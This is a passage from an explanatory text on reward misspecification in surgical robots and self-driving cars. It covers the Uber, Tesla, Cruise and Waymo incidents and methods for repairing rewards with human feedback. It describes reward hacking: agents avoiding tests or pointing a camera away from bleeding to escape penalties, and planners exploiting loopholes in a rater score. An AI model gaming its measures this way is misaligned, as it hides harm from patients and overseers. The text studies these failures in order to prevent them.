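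Riachi and colleagues cite an explanation by Gottesman and colleagues. Doctors had treated the sickest patients aggressively, and those patients had high organ-failure scores because they were so ill. Aggressive treatment was therefore associated with low reward in the records. The records included no comparable patients whom doctors had left untreated, so the agent couldn't learn that doing less would have been worse.

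The same thing could easily happen in surgery. Surgeons may add extra stitches where the tissue is fragile and therefore more likely to leak. An agent trained on records of these operations could conclude that extra stitches cause leaks.

Riachi and colleagues also warn that an agent that chooses which tests to order might avoid blood tests so that it doesn't receive evidence that an infection is getting worse. In one LapGym task, a surgical agent controls both the camera and the hook. If a designer penalised visible bleeding in such a task, the agent could similarly reduce the penalty by pointing the camera away from the bleeding, like the hypothetical cleaning robot that avoids seeing dirt.

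Potential-based shaping can use early measurements without letting them replace the outcome, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. The true reward would depend only on how the patient recovers, and the potential would be an estimate of risk, such as the chance of a leak given the stitches so far. Riachi and colleagues mention the risk of death as a possible potential for treatment decisions. The agent would still need outcomes to learn from, so the shortage of patients would remain a problem, though a smaller one.

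### Constraints and supervision

Until rewards measure more of what patients need, a designer can limit the harm from a bad reward with hard constraints, such as a maximum force or a region that the instrument must not leave. This approach suits surgery better than driving in one respect, because a surgeon can often mark before the operation where the instrument should not go. But the tissue that the robot has to cut may lie right against tissue that it has to spare, so a boundary that protects the whole liver with a comfortable margin could also keep the hook away from the gallbladder. Similarly, a force limit that is safe for healthy tissue may still allow the robot to tear inflamed tissue.

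Shahid and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation in line with regulations. They cite work showing that an agent can learn surgical tasks within hard safety limits without excessive computation, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the low figure. Limits that hold in a simulator also need testing on real equipment. In the seven studies that compared simulated and real performance, success rates on the real robot ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower.

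The other safeguard is a surgeon who watches and can take over. This works well for slow errors, such as a loop drifting away from its mark, but less well for a cut, which nobody can undo. LapGym's agents choose an action every tenth of a second, so they would choose ten more actions in the second a surgeon might need to react.

A robot could give the surgeon more time by announcing each step and waiting for approval. The gallbladder robot already produces its instructions in words, and its designers want people to be able to correct it by speaking. A surgeon who hears that the robot is about to clip the wrong tube can stop it. Approving the step wouldn't protect the patient from a clip applied too roughly, so the force limit would still be necessary.

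In the research that Shahid and colleagues reviewed, no injury to a surgical patient was traced to an agent's reward. There was hardly any opportunity for such an injury, because no agent of this kind was reported to have operated autonomously on a living person. Their search also covered only research databases, not hospitals' incident reports. The absence of reported injuries therefore reflects how little these agents have done outside the laboratory and is not evidence that their rewards are safe.

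## Judging self-driving cars on the road

Surgical agents have hardly left the laboratory, but driverless taxis carry paying passengers every day. When one drives badly, police reports, recall filings and videos record what it did, but they rarely show what its software was optimising, because companies do not publish their full objectives. Investigators or the company have documented the design choice behind the behaviour in a few incidents, while others still have several possible explanations.

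### Telling a wrong objective from other failures

Driving software has to perceive its surroundings, predict how other road users will move, choose a plan and carry it out. Suppose a car stops for a school bus that is letting children off, then drives past while the bus's red lights are still flashing. The fault could lie at any of these stages:

| What failed | What the car's internal records would contain |
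|---|---|
| Perception | A bus with no flashing lights |
| Prediction | Flashing lights, but a forecast that no child will cross |
| Objective | The correct lights and forecast, but a higher score for passing than for waiting |
| Execution | A plan to stay put, which the car did not follow |

A bystander sees the same thing in all four cases. Perception and objective are especially hard to separate from outside, because both enter the same calculation. Suppose the car passes the bus whenever

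$$p\,C < w\,t$$

where $p$ is its estimate of the probability that the bus is still loading, $C$ is the penalty for passing a loading bus, $w$ is the cost of each second of waiting and $t$ is the expected wait in seconds. If the wait is 20 seconds at 1 point per second, a car with a penalty of 1,000 waits unless $p$ is below 2%. When glare hides the lights and $p$ drops to 1%, it drives on, and perception is at fault. A car with a penalty of only 20 drives on even when $p$ is 90%, because the expected penalty is 18. Its perception is fine and its objective is wrong, but the two videos would look alike.

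A pattern across many incidents is more informative than a single one. If a company's cars pass buses mostly in low sun, perception is the likely cause. If they do so mostly when traffic is queuing behind them, the objective may put too much weight on keeping traffic moving. The company can test this more directly by replaying an incident in a simulator and giving the planner perfect information about the bus. If the car still drives past, better cameras won't help. An outsider can't run this test without the software.

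### Uber's delay before braking

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was approaching at 45 mph (72 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

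The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, as Smart Cities Dive reported, but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, pedestrian and "other". With each change, it treated her as a new object and lost her earlier path, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The investigators also found that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", as quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

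The car then held back the brakes for one more second. Uber's engineers had added this delay, which they called action suppression, to keep the car from braking violently for false alarms. During the delay, the car sounded an alert for the operator to take over.

The proxy here was the absence of sudden braking. It served the people in the car, who dislike being thrown forward, and drivers behind, who might hit a car that stops for no reason. But it did not account for a person in front of the car who might be hit unless the car braked suddenly.

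The car was travelling at 45 mph and was 24 metres from Herzberg when it recognised the emergency. By a rough calculation, braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have slowed it to about 18 mph before impact. Braking after the one-second delay, with 4 metres left, would have slowed it only to about 42 mph.

Most of the blame for the crash still belongs to perception and prediction rather than the delay. When the software first detected Herzberg, the car was 113 metres away and needed about 29 metres to stop. If the software had tracked her and predicted her path, the car could have stopped in time. The delay was a choice about what to value, and it made those failures more dangerous. It also relied on the operator reacting within a second, and the Tempe police concluded that the operator had been watching a television programme.

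### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's rolling stop is a clearer case, because the car did what its designers intended. Some versions of Tesla's driver-assistance software let the car roll through an all-way stop junction without stopping. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*, the recall filing from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists seven conditions that all had to hold. For example, the driver had to have enabled the function in the car's profile settings, the car had to be moving at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h), and the software had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.

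The Drive reported that drivers who selected the "Average" or "Assertive" profile saw a notice that the car might perform rolling stops. Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles (NHTSA, 2022) and removed the function with a software update. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, responded that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). Tesla acknowledged in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* that entering the junction without stopping may increase the risk of collision, but said it knew of no crashes or injuries from it.

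Tesla used a junction that looked empty as a proxy for one where stopping was unnecessary. This benefited the driver by saving a few seconds and making the car behave like many human drivers. But the proxy did not account for the law or for anyone the cameras had failed to detect, since the conditions covered only detected pedestrians. A full stop gives the car more time to find a pedestrian it has overlooked, and the function removed that time in the cases where the software had found nobody.

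A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles because the software could drive straight from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely or break speed limits (Fortune, 2023). The turn-lane error could come from misreading the road markings, so this recall is weaker evidence about Tesla's objectives.

Tesla lets drivers choose how assertively the car behaves. In October 2025, it brought back a profile called Mad Max, which makes the car drive faster than the other profiles do. The same month, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars had run red lights and driven against traffic with their driving software engaged. Those reports do not establish whether a profile was responsible. One problem with profiles is that the driver picks the trade-off between speed and caution, while pedestrians bear part of the risk and have no say in the choice.

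### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise explained the manoeuvre in its recall filing to NHTSA that November. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and it was designed to pull the car out of traffic after some side impacts. The company changed the software so that the car would stay where it was after a crash like this one.

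The proxy was a clear traffic lane. Clearing the lane helped the drivers behind and kept passengers from sitting in a stopped car in the middle of the road, but the proxy didn't account for someone being under the car. As in Tempe, perception failed first. If the software had correctly located the woman, a reasonable objective would have kept the car still. But because crash sensors make mistakes, a designer can require the car to check underneath, or wait for a person to check, before it moves. Cruise lost its California permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

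### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025), and Waymo recalled its software that December.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and moved out of the way.

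The proxy, staying out of a bus's path, served everyone on the bus but did not account for children who might be crossing the road. The feature existed before the August release but had not caused this behaviour, so the wrong order of priorities went undetected until a change elsewhere in the software triggered the problem. Waymo changed the order so that clearing the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

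Waymo installed the update on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo also believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November. Some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but incidents after 17 November can't have. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, the latest on 12 January.

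NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes that incident in detail. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. The investigation is still open, but the old order of priorities isn't needed to explain what the car did in the preliminary account, because a car with a good objective would have done the same after the wrong answer.

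So the same illegal manoeuvre probably had at least two causes, and reordering the priorities could fix only one of them. Waymo's decision to let a car unsure about a bus rely on a single remote answer also involved a different kind of objective. Waymo could instead have made the car wait until the lights stopped flashing, though this would sometimes have held up traffic behind a parked bus.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted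 Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Neither statement shows whether the update worked. Waymo had deployed the faulty release widely only in mid-September 2025, so the period before the update was short. Suppose its cars illegally passed 20 school buses in the two months before the update and 30 in the eight school months after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the update, even though the monthly number fell from 10 to fewer than 4. A better test would compare the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the update. Citations are a poor substitute because a car receives one only if a camera or police officer catches it and someone follows up. Schools were also closed for part of the time since March, so the cars would have encountered fewer stopped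 buses.

### Floods, closed lanes and police officers

The evidence about causes varies widely across four other Waymo recalls in 2026. In April, an empty car on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that it could not safely cross, but drove on at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that might slow but not stop in such conditions. The planner may have set too small a penalty for driving into deep water, or the software may have detected the water but underestimated its depth. Waymo's interim remedy was to restrict where and when the cars could drive, which avoids the situation but doesn't show which explanation is right.

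The next recall concerned construction zones on freeways. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes such events to wrongly prioritising avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first explanation concerns the objective and the second perception. The update changed both, so even if it had worked completely, it would not have shown which mattered more.

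Waymo began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June, but between 1 October and 6 November they were involved in eight incidents in closed lanes, followed by three more on 9 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) also describes a car that tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California barred Waymo from its freeways in mid-November, and the company then stopped freeway driving across the US.

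On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, which together appear to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One is for closed freeway lanes, and the company is still working on a remedy. The other is for junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished the update for it on 6 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The blocked view suggests that the software lost track of the officer's instruction, but a car designed to give caution enough weight would also have waited until it could see the officer again.

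A self-driving car's objective can be in question even when every component works. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA (2026) notes that it was drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby, and that Waymo reported minor injuries. Even if the car detected the child as early as anyone could have and braked as hard as it could, there is still the question of how much it should have slowed down beforehand, given the school and the time of day. The answer depends on how the objective weighs a few seconds of travel time against the risk of hitting a child the car can't yet detect.

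### What companies disclose

Recall filings show parts of an objective, such as Waymo's priority for buses, but only after something has gone wrong. The form that companies send to NHTSA has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo left it blank in its filings on school buses, floods and construction zones, and put any explanation in the description of the defect. None of the three filings includes a penalty, a weight or a threshold, so an outsider can't calculate an indifference point for Waymo's cars as Knox and colleagues did for published research.

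In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), a team at Waymo combined imitation of human driving with reinforcement learning, using a simple reward that penalised collisions and leaving the road. The system learned the rest, including comfortable and courteous driving, through imitation. The combination failed less often in difficult scenarios than imitation alone. The paper shows that Waymo has experimented with rewards like those in academic work, but it does not show what reward, if any, the company used to train the software now in its taxis.

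Anca Dragan, a robotics researcher, spent one day a week at Waymo for six years. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024), she recalled worrying about how to define passenger comfort and how to tell a car when it may cross a double line. She said researchers used to pretend that they could simply write down the reward function, and have since moved towards learning it from people.

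Companies have some legitimate reasons to keep a car's objective secret. Publishing it would help competitors, and a pedestrian or driver who knew exactly when the car yields could exploit that. The objective would also be hard to interpret if the car was trained partly by imitation, because much of it would be spread across a neural network. But a company could disclose which of two outcomes its car ranks higher, such as waiting two minutes behind a stopped bus or passing it, without publishing any code. These rankings would be enough to test for many of the faults described here.

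### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Incident counts are a poor measure of overall safety without the distance driven. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer crashes than human drivers over the same distance. Rivers cites its latest figure, from September 2026, as 95% fewer serious crashes. In December 2025, shortly before Waymo filed the school-bus recall, its safety chief said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*), which is a reduction of about 92%.

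Neither headline figure comes with a range of uncertainty, but an earlier study by Waymo's own researchers includes one. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks for the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%. The true reduction could therefore have been modest or almost total, but it was very unlikely to be zero.

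The interval is wide because serious crashes are rare. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over some distance and the driverless fleet had one. The reduction is 95%, but the fleet could easily have had none or four by chance, and a standard calculation gives an interval from 72% to more than 99%. Deaths are even rarer, with US drivers involved in roughly one per 100 million miles. The California Assembly Transportation Committee gives Waymo's total since 2023 as 61.5 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would more likely than not cover that distance without a death. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, at the usual 95% level, that it was safer than human drivers.

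Waymo's authorship is a reason to read the results carefully, but not to dismiss them. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check the number of crashes, but they depend on the company for the number of miles driven. The choice of human benchmark also matters. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, while a robotaxi's sensors record every scrape, so a raw comparison would make the robotaxi look worse than it is. Serious injuries are a better basis for comparison because few of them go unreported. Comparing a city robotaxi with drivers on all US roads would also be misleading.

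A study's results also depend on whether it counts all crashes or only those in which the driverless car hit something. Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes between September 2016 and March 2018 while driving themselves, but were the striking vehicle in only two, according to Smart Cities Dive. Counting only those two would overstate the safety of a car that brakes for no reason and gets hit from behind.

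On this evidence, Waymo's cars are probably much safer than the average human driver on the roads where they have driven most. Their objective could still be wrong in situations too rare to affect the average. The rewards audited earlier allowed absurd numbers of crashes, yet agents trained with similar rewards often drove far better than those rewards required. A low crash rate is evidence about the whole system, including its maps, sensors, remote staff and limits on where it drives.

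### What crash rates leave out

None of the passes covered by the school-bus recall caused a collision, and Waymo reported no collisions in the closed freeway lanes. These incidents therefore add nothing to its crash rate, which reflects a hazard only after it causes a crash. Rivers reports that California's motor vehicle department still judged Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", because workers and their equipment were in the zones its cars kept entering.

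A crash record also leaves out harm that involves no danger of a collision. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said that its cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that a light was out, and that so many requests came at once that they piled up. Stopping was cautious for each car, but many cars stopping together obstructed the city during an emergency. If one stopped car delays 60 drivers by two minutes each, they lose two hours in total, but the car's crash record doesn't change.

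The harm can be far greater when the vehicle behind is an ambulance. San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of cases in 2023 in which robotaxis got in the way of its crews. Crash databases do not include patients whose treatment starts late, and it is hard to prove afterwards that the delay affected the outcome. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, driverless cars must stay out of areas that emergency services have closed off, and any already inside must leave. The rules also require companies to report more data.

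These omissions matter because a company that judges its cars mainly by crashes has a reason to make them stop whenever they are unsure. Stopping reduces the company's measured risk but delays everyone behind the car. Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre was the opposite error, because the car moved to clear the lane when it should have stayed still. A useful scorecard would therefore report blocked lanes, delayed emergency vehicles and traffic violations alongside injuries, each per million miles.

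### Miles per disengagement

For years, the most widely quoted figure for self-driving cars was the distance they drove per disengagement. A disengagement happens when the software gives up control or a safety driver takes over. The figure is easy to calculate, and a company whose cars constantly disengage is clearly not ready to remove the safety driver. But it is a poor way to compare companies or to judge a car that already drives without a safety driver.

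The distance a car drives between takeovers depends heavily on the road. A car may go 20,000 miles on an empty motorway and only 1,000 in a city centre, so a company can raise its average by testing on easier roads. It can also tell safety drivers to step in later. Suppose a team has 100 takeovers in 100,000 miles, and 90 of them are precautionary. If it tells its drivers to stop making precautionary takeovers, its score rises from 1,000 miles per takeover to 10,000, even though the software is the same and the test has become more dangerous.

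A takeover also counts the same whether the car was about to hit a cyclist or had only hesitated at a junction. And the measure becomes less useful as safety drivers disappear, because a car with nobody at the wheel has no driver to take over. It may still ask a remote assistant for help, as the Waymo car in Austin did. Companies with California permits drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the Assembly committee, and nearly half of those were driverless.

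Finally, an operator has to be paying attention to take over. The NTSB recorded that the car in Tempe had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when it reached Herzberg. An operator who watched television for that whole time would not take over, so there would be no disengagements to count.

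## Repairing a reward with human feedback

Waymo changed its cars' order of priorities after they had driven past stopped school buses, and Tesla removed the rolling stop through a recall. Both companies made these changes after their software had gone wrong on public roads. Researchers have developed ways to use human judgement earlier and more systematically. These methods differ mainly in what people have to supply, from a single written reward to thousands of ratings.

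### The written reward as evidence

A designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind, so Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants rather than a definition of it. They assume that a designer is likely to write a reward that leads to behaviour the designer likes in the training setting.

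The designer supplies the reward and a model of the setting for which they wrote it. The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. Find out how an agent would behave in the training setting if it pursued the written reward.
2. Take many candidates for the true reward, and work out how good that behaviour would be under each one.
3. Give each candidate a probability. A candidate is more probable if the written reward would have been a good choice for someone who wanted it.
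4. In a new setting, draw a sample of candidates and choose the trajectory with the best worst-case return across the sample.

In the third step, a candidate with weights $w$ gets the probability

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\;P(w)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the written reward and $\tilde\phi$ lists the average amounts of time, hard braking and so on that it produces in training. $P(w)$ is the prior probability of the candidate $w$, and $\beta$ is larger when we assume a more skilled designer. $Z(w)$ measures how well the other rewards the designer could have written would have done under $w$. Without $Z(w)$, the formula would favour candidates that give high scores to everything.

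Suppose a designer tests a car in a dry city and writes a reward of −1 per minute. The true reward might also add −20, 0 or +20 for driving through a flooded street. All three candidates fit the evidence equally well, because the city has no floods. The car then meets a flood on a 10-minute route, with a 15-minute detour available. Under the written reward, the flooded street scores −10 and the detour −15, so the car drives through the flood. The average of the three candidates gives the same scores, because the −20 and +20 cancel out. In the worst case, the flooded street scores −30 and the detour still scores −15, so a car that chooses the route with the better worst case takes the detour.

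Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a grid where a simulated robot had to reach a target. The training maps contained dirt and grass, and the test maps also contained lava, which the written reward did not cover. A robot that simply maximized the written reward often drove into the lava, while a robot using the cautious method mostly avoided it. The method still worked when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements of each square, but it worked less well when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the known terrains.

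The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises. If the flooded street in the example were a new tunnel that cut the trip to 5 minutes, its worst case would be −25 and the car would still take the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected progress to come from asking the designer further questions. Their calculations also require solving a planning problem for many possible rewards, which is slow in a complicated setting.

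A more basic limit is that the written reward has to work well in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward and writes one that roughly achieves it in training. The reward of −1 per minute breaks this assumption because it produces hard braking on ordinary test drives. The algorithm would infer that the designer doesn't mind it. The method can therefore protect a passenger in situations the designer never considered, but not in familiar ones the designer misjudged.

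### Showing the designer edge cases early

Designers usually revise a reward when they come across a scene in which it fails. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes an algorithm meant to find those scenes before the car is on the road. Like inverse reward design, it starts with a written reward and a set of candidates for the true one. It samples possible scenes from a simulator and estimates how much the designer's response to each would narrow down the candidates. The designer sees the most informative scene and revises the reward, either for that scene alone or for all the scenes so far, and the cycle repeats.

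Human feedback on a scene helps choose between plausible rewards only if those rewards would make the car drive differently there. One example is a gap in traffic that the car would enter under one reward and pass up under another.

He and Dragan tested their method of choosing scenes on a simplified driving task, in which a car had to merge into the leftmost lane among traffic cones and cars moving at constant speed. The reward had six terms, including speed, lane position and distance to other cars. They compared the scenes their method chose with random scenes and with the most crowded ones. With simulated designers, their method got closer to the true reward than either alternative. Crowding did not reliably show which scenes would be useful. In one scene, a nearly empty road with two other cars was enough to make the car crash.

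They also recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards over four rounds. The researchers counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. The rewards from the assisted method led to the fewest violations. Some of the scenes that the experts judged most harshly, such as a near miss with another car, involved no violation, so a search for rule violations would not have found them.

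The designer still has to recognise bad driving and know how to fix it. The algorithm also can't propose a scene that the simulator can't generate, so a simulator without school buses would never have revealed Waymo's problem with them. And cars that hold a constant speed don't react to being cut off, although other drivers' reactions are much of what makes merging difficult.

### Lowering the scores that are too high

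Both of these methods ask the designer for reward functions, which few passengers or surgeons could write. Preference-based reward repair asks people only which of two runs they prefer. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a written reward and a safe reference policy, such as an older controller or one that copies a few human demonstrations. Then they repeat a cycle:

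1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy, and pair up their trajectories.
3. Ask a person which trajectory in each pair is better.
4. Train a neural network to produce a correction $g$, and add it to the written reward.

Many corrections could satisfy the same choices. In the earlier example of a car at a highway ramp, the reward for average speed gave 27 points for blocking the ramp and 25 for merging. Someone who prefers merging could be satisfied by adding 3 points to merging or by subtracting 3 from blocking. The algorithm favours subtracting, because it chooses $g$ to minimise

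$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{ranked correctly}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{ranked wrongly}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big]$$

The first term uses the same probability formula as Christiano and colleagues and is small when the corrected reward agrees with people's choices. The second discourages any correction to pairs that the written reward already ranked correctly. The third discourages changing the score of the better trajectory in a wrongly ranked pair, so the fix with the smallest penalty is to lower the worse one's score. This suits rewards that score something too highly, as most do in the known examples of reward hacking. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink over the rounds, so the algorithm can eventually raise scores too.

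The restriction matters because the reference policy has faults. If it merges but brakes needlessly, adding points to its trajectories would also reward the braking. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the last two terms, they saw this kind of error, and the repaired rewards became less stable.

They tested the method in four simulations: the highway merge, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and a small grid where the agent waters tomatoes. After two rounds of repair, their agents did substantially better than agents with rewards learned from scratch in three of the simulations, and about equally well in the highway merge. By the end, repair matched or beat every alternative in all four and also outperformed the reference policies. Correcting a flawed reward can therefore take fewer human choices than learning a new one, although this advantage did not appear in the highway merge,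 the only driving task.

In these tests, a program made the choices instead of people. It sampled them from the true reward, with some random errors, because hiring experts for so many comparisons would have cost too much. Real people's errors are less random, like those of the evaluators who mistook a hovering hand for a grasp. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference. The proof assumes error-free choices and a comparison of every possible pair of trajectories, so it offers little assurance about a real car.

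### Checking weights against people's choices

A designer may only want to know whether a set of weights matches what people prefer. The trajectory alignment coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, answers this without training an agent. A stakeholder ranks pairs of trajectories, the reward function ranks the same pairs by return, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

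$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In the paper's driving example, a successful trip gets a reward of 10, staying parked gets 0 and a crash gets −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected reward of 4, so the reward ranks it above parking. Suppose a passenger would rather stay parked than take that gamble, but otherwise ranks the options as the reward does. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs these four options make and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

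Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the coefficient, provided that the trajectories start from the same situations, so a designer can check a shaped reward without first removing the shaping. But the coefficient counts every pair equally. A reward that ranks a crash above a parked car and ranks the other 99 of 100 pairs correctly scores 0.98, so a designer should read the list of disagreements as well as the score.

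The coefficient seems to help designers. In a first study, 11 practitioners chose between finished reward functions for the hunger-and-thirst task, and they chose one that worked 41% more often with the coefficient. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, then gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting eight weights for a game about landing a spacecraft. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better landing in 148 pairs of clips. All the participants could see the returns for 15 of these pairs, and six participants also saw the coefficient.

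Agents trained on the weights from those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five participants' weights. The six also reported a 30% lower workload. With groups this small, the standard errors are about 20 percentage points each, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The work was still hard even with the coefficient, as participants changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it.

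Muslimani and colleagues therefore also used an algorithm to choose the weights. They replaced the count of matching pairs with a smooth version that the algorithm could maximise, and tested it in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The algorithm learned a collision weight close to zero from comparisons that favoured aggressive driving, whereas the game's default penalty was 0.5. The resulting agent hit other cars more often than one trained on the default reward, and it did not finish in a significantly better position.

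The method worked as intended, since the researchers had defined aggressive driving partly by its collisions. On a public road, the same result would be a problem if only people who choose an assertive profile supplied the comparisons, because pedestrians would have no say in how the car drives, just as they have none in Tesla's profiles.

### When the ratings become the target

Human ratings can have loopholes too. For Waymo's benchmark *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected rare and difficult scenes from recorded drives. Trained raters scored three possible five-second paths for each scene from 0 to 10. Every path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Two 1-point faults can therefore lose a path as many points as one safety fault, which a strict ranking of rules would not allow, although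 raters may deduct more when a path has several faults.

The rater feedback score compares a planner's path with the rated ones at 3 and 5 seconds. Around each rated path is a box, which at higher speeds extends 1 metre to each side and 4 metres forward and back at 3 seconds, and nearly twice as far at 5 seconds. Inside the box, the planner gets the rating of that path. Outside it, the score falls quickly:

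$$\text{score} = \text{rating} \times 0.1^{\,\max(e - 1,\; 0)}$$

Here $e$ is the planner's distance from the rated path divided by the size of the box, in whichever direction gives the larger ratio. At each of the two times, only the planner's best match among the three paths counts. The final score is the average of the two results, with a minimum of 4.

Suppose the best path is rated 10, and the planner is 1.5 metres to one side of it at 3 seconds but inside the box at 5 seconds. The planner scores 10 × 0.1^0.5 = 3.2 on the first check and 10 on the second, an average of 6.6 if the other two paths are no closer.

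Xu and colleagues designed the score because the usual measure, distance from what the recorded driver did, penalises a planner for any other sensible choice. Across 19 systems, the two measures were only mildly related. But the score soon became a training reward as well, including for Poutine, the best system that Xu and colleagues describe in detail.

*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang et al., 2026) describes two loopholes in training an agent on the score. The score depends on the car's position at only two moments, so a car could swerve towards a cyclist at 4 seconds and lose no points if it is back in the box around a rated path at 5 seconds. The score also counts only the best match, so the agent can learn to follow whichever highly rated path is easiest to imitate.

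Their method, DIAL, uses a different reward for training. It checks the path at every second from 1 to 5, and it replaces the best match with a weighted sum over all the rated paths:

$$\tilde R = \sum_p \frac{e^{0.3\,y_p}}{\sum_q e^{0.3\,y_q}}\; y_p\, d_p$$

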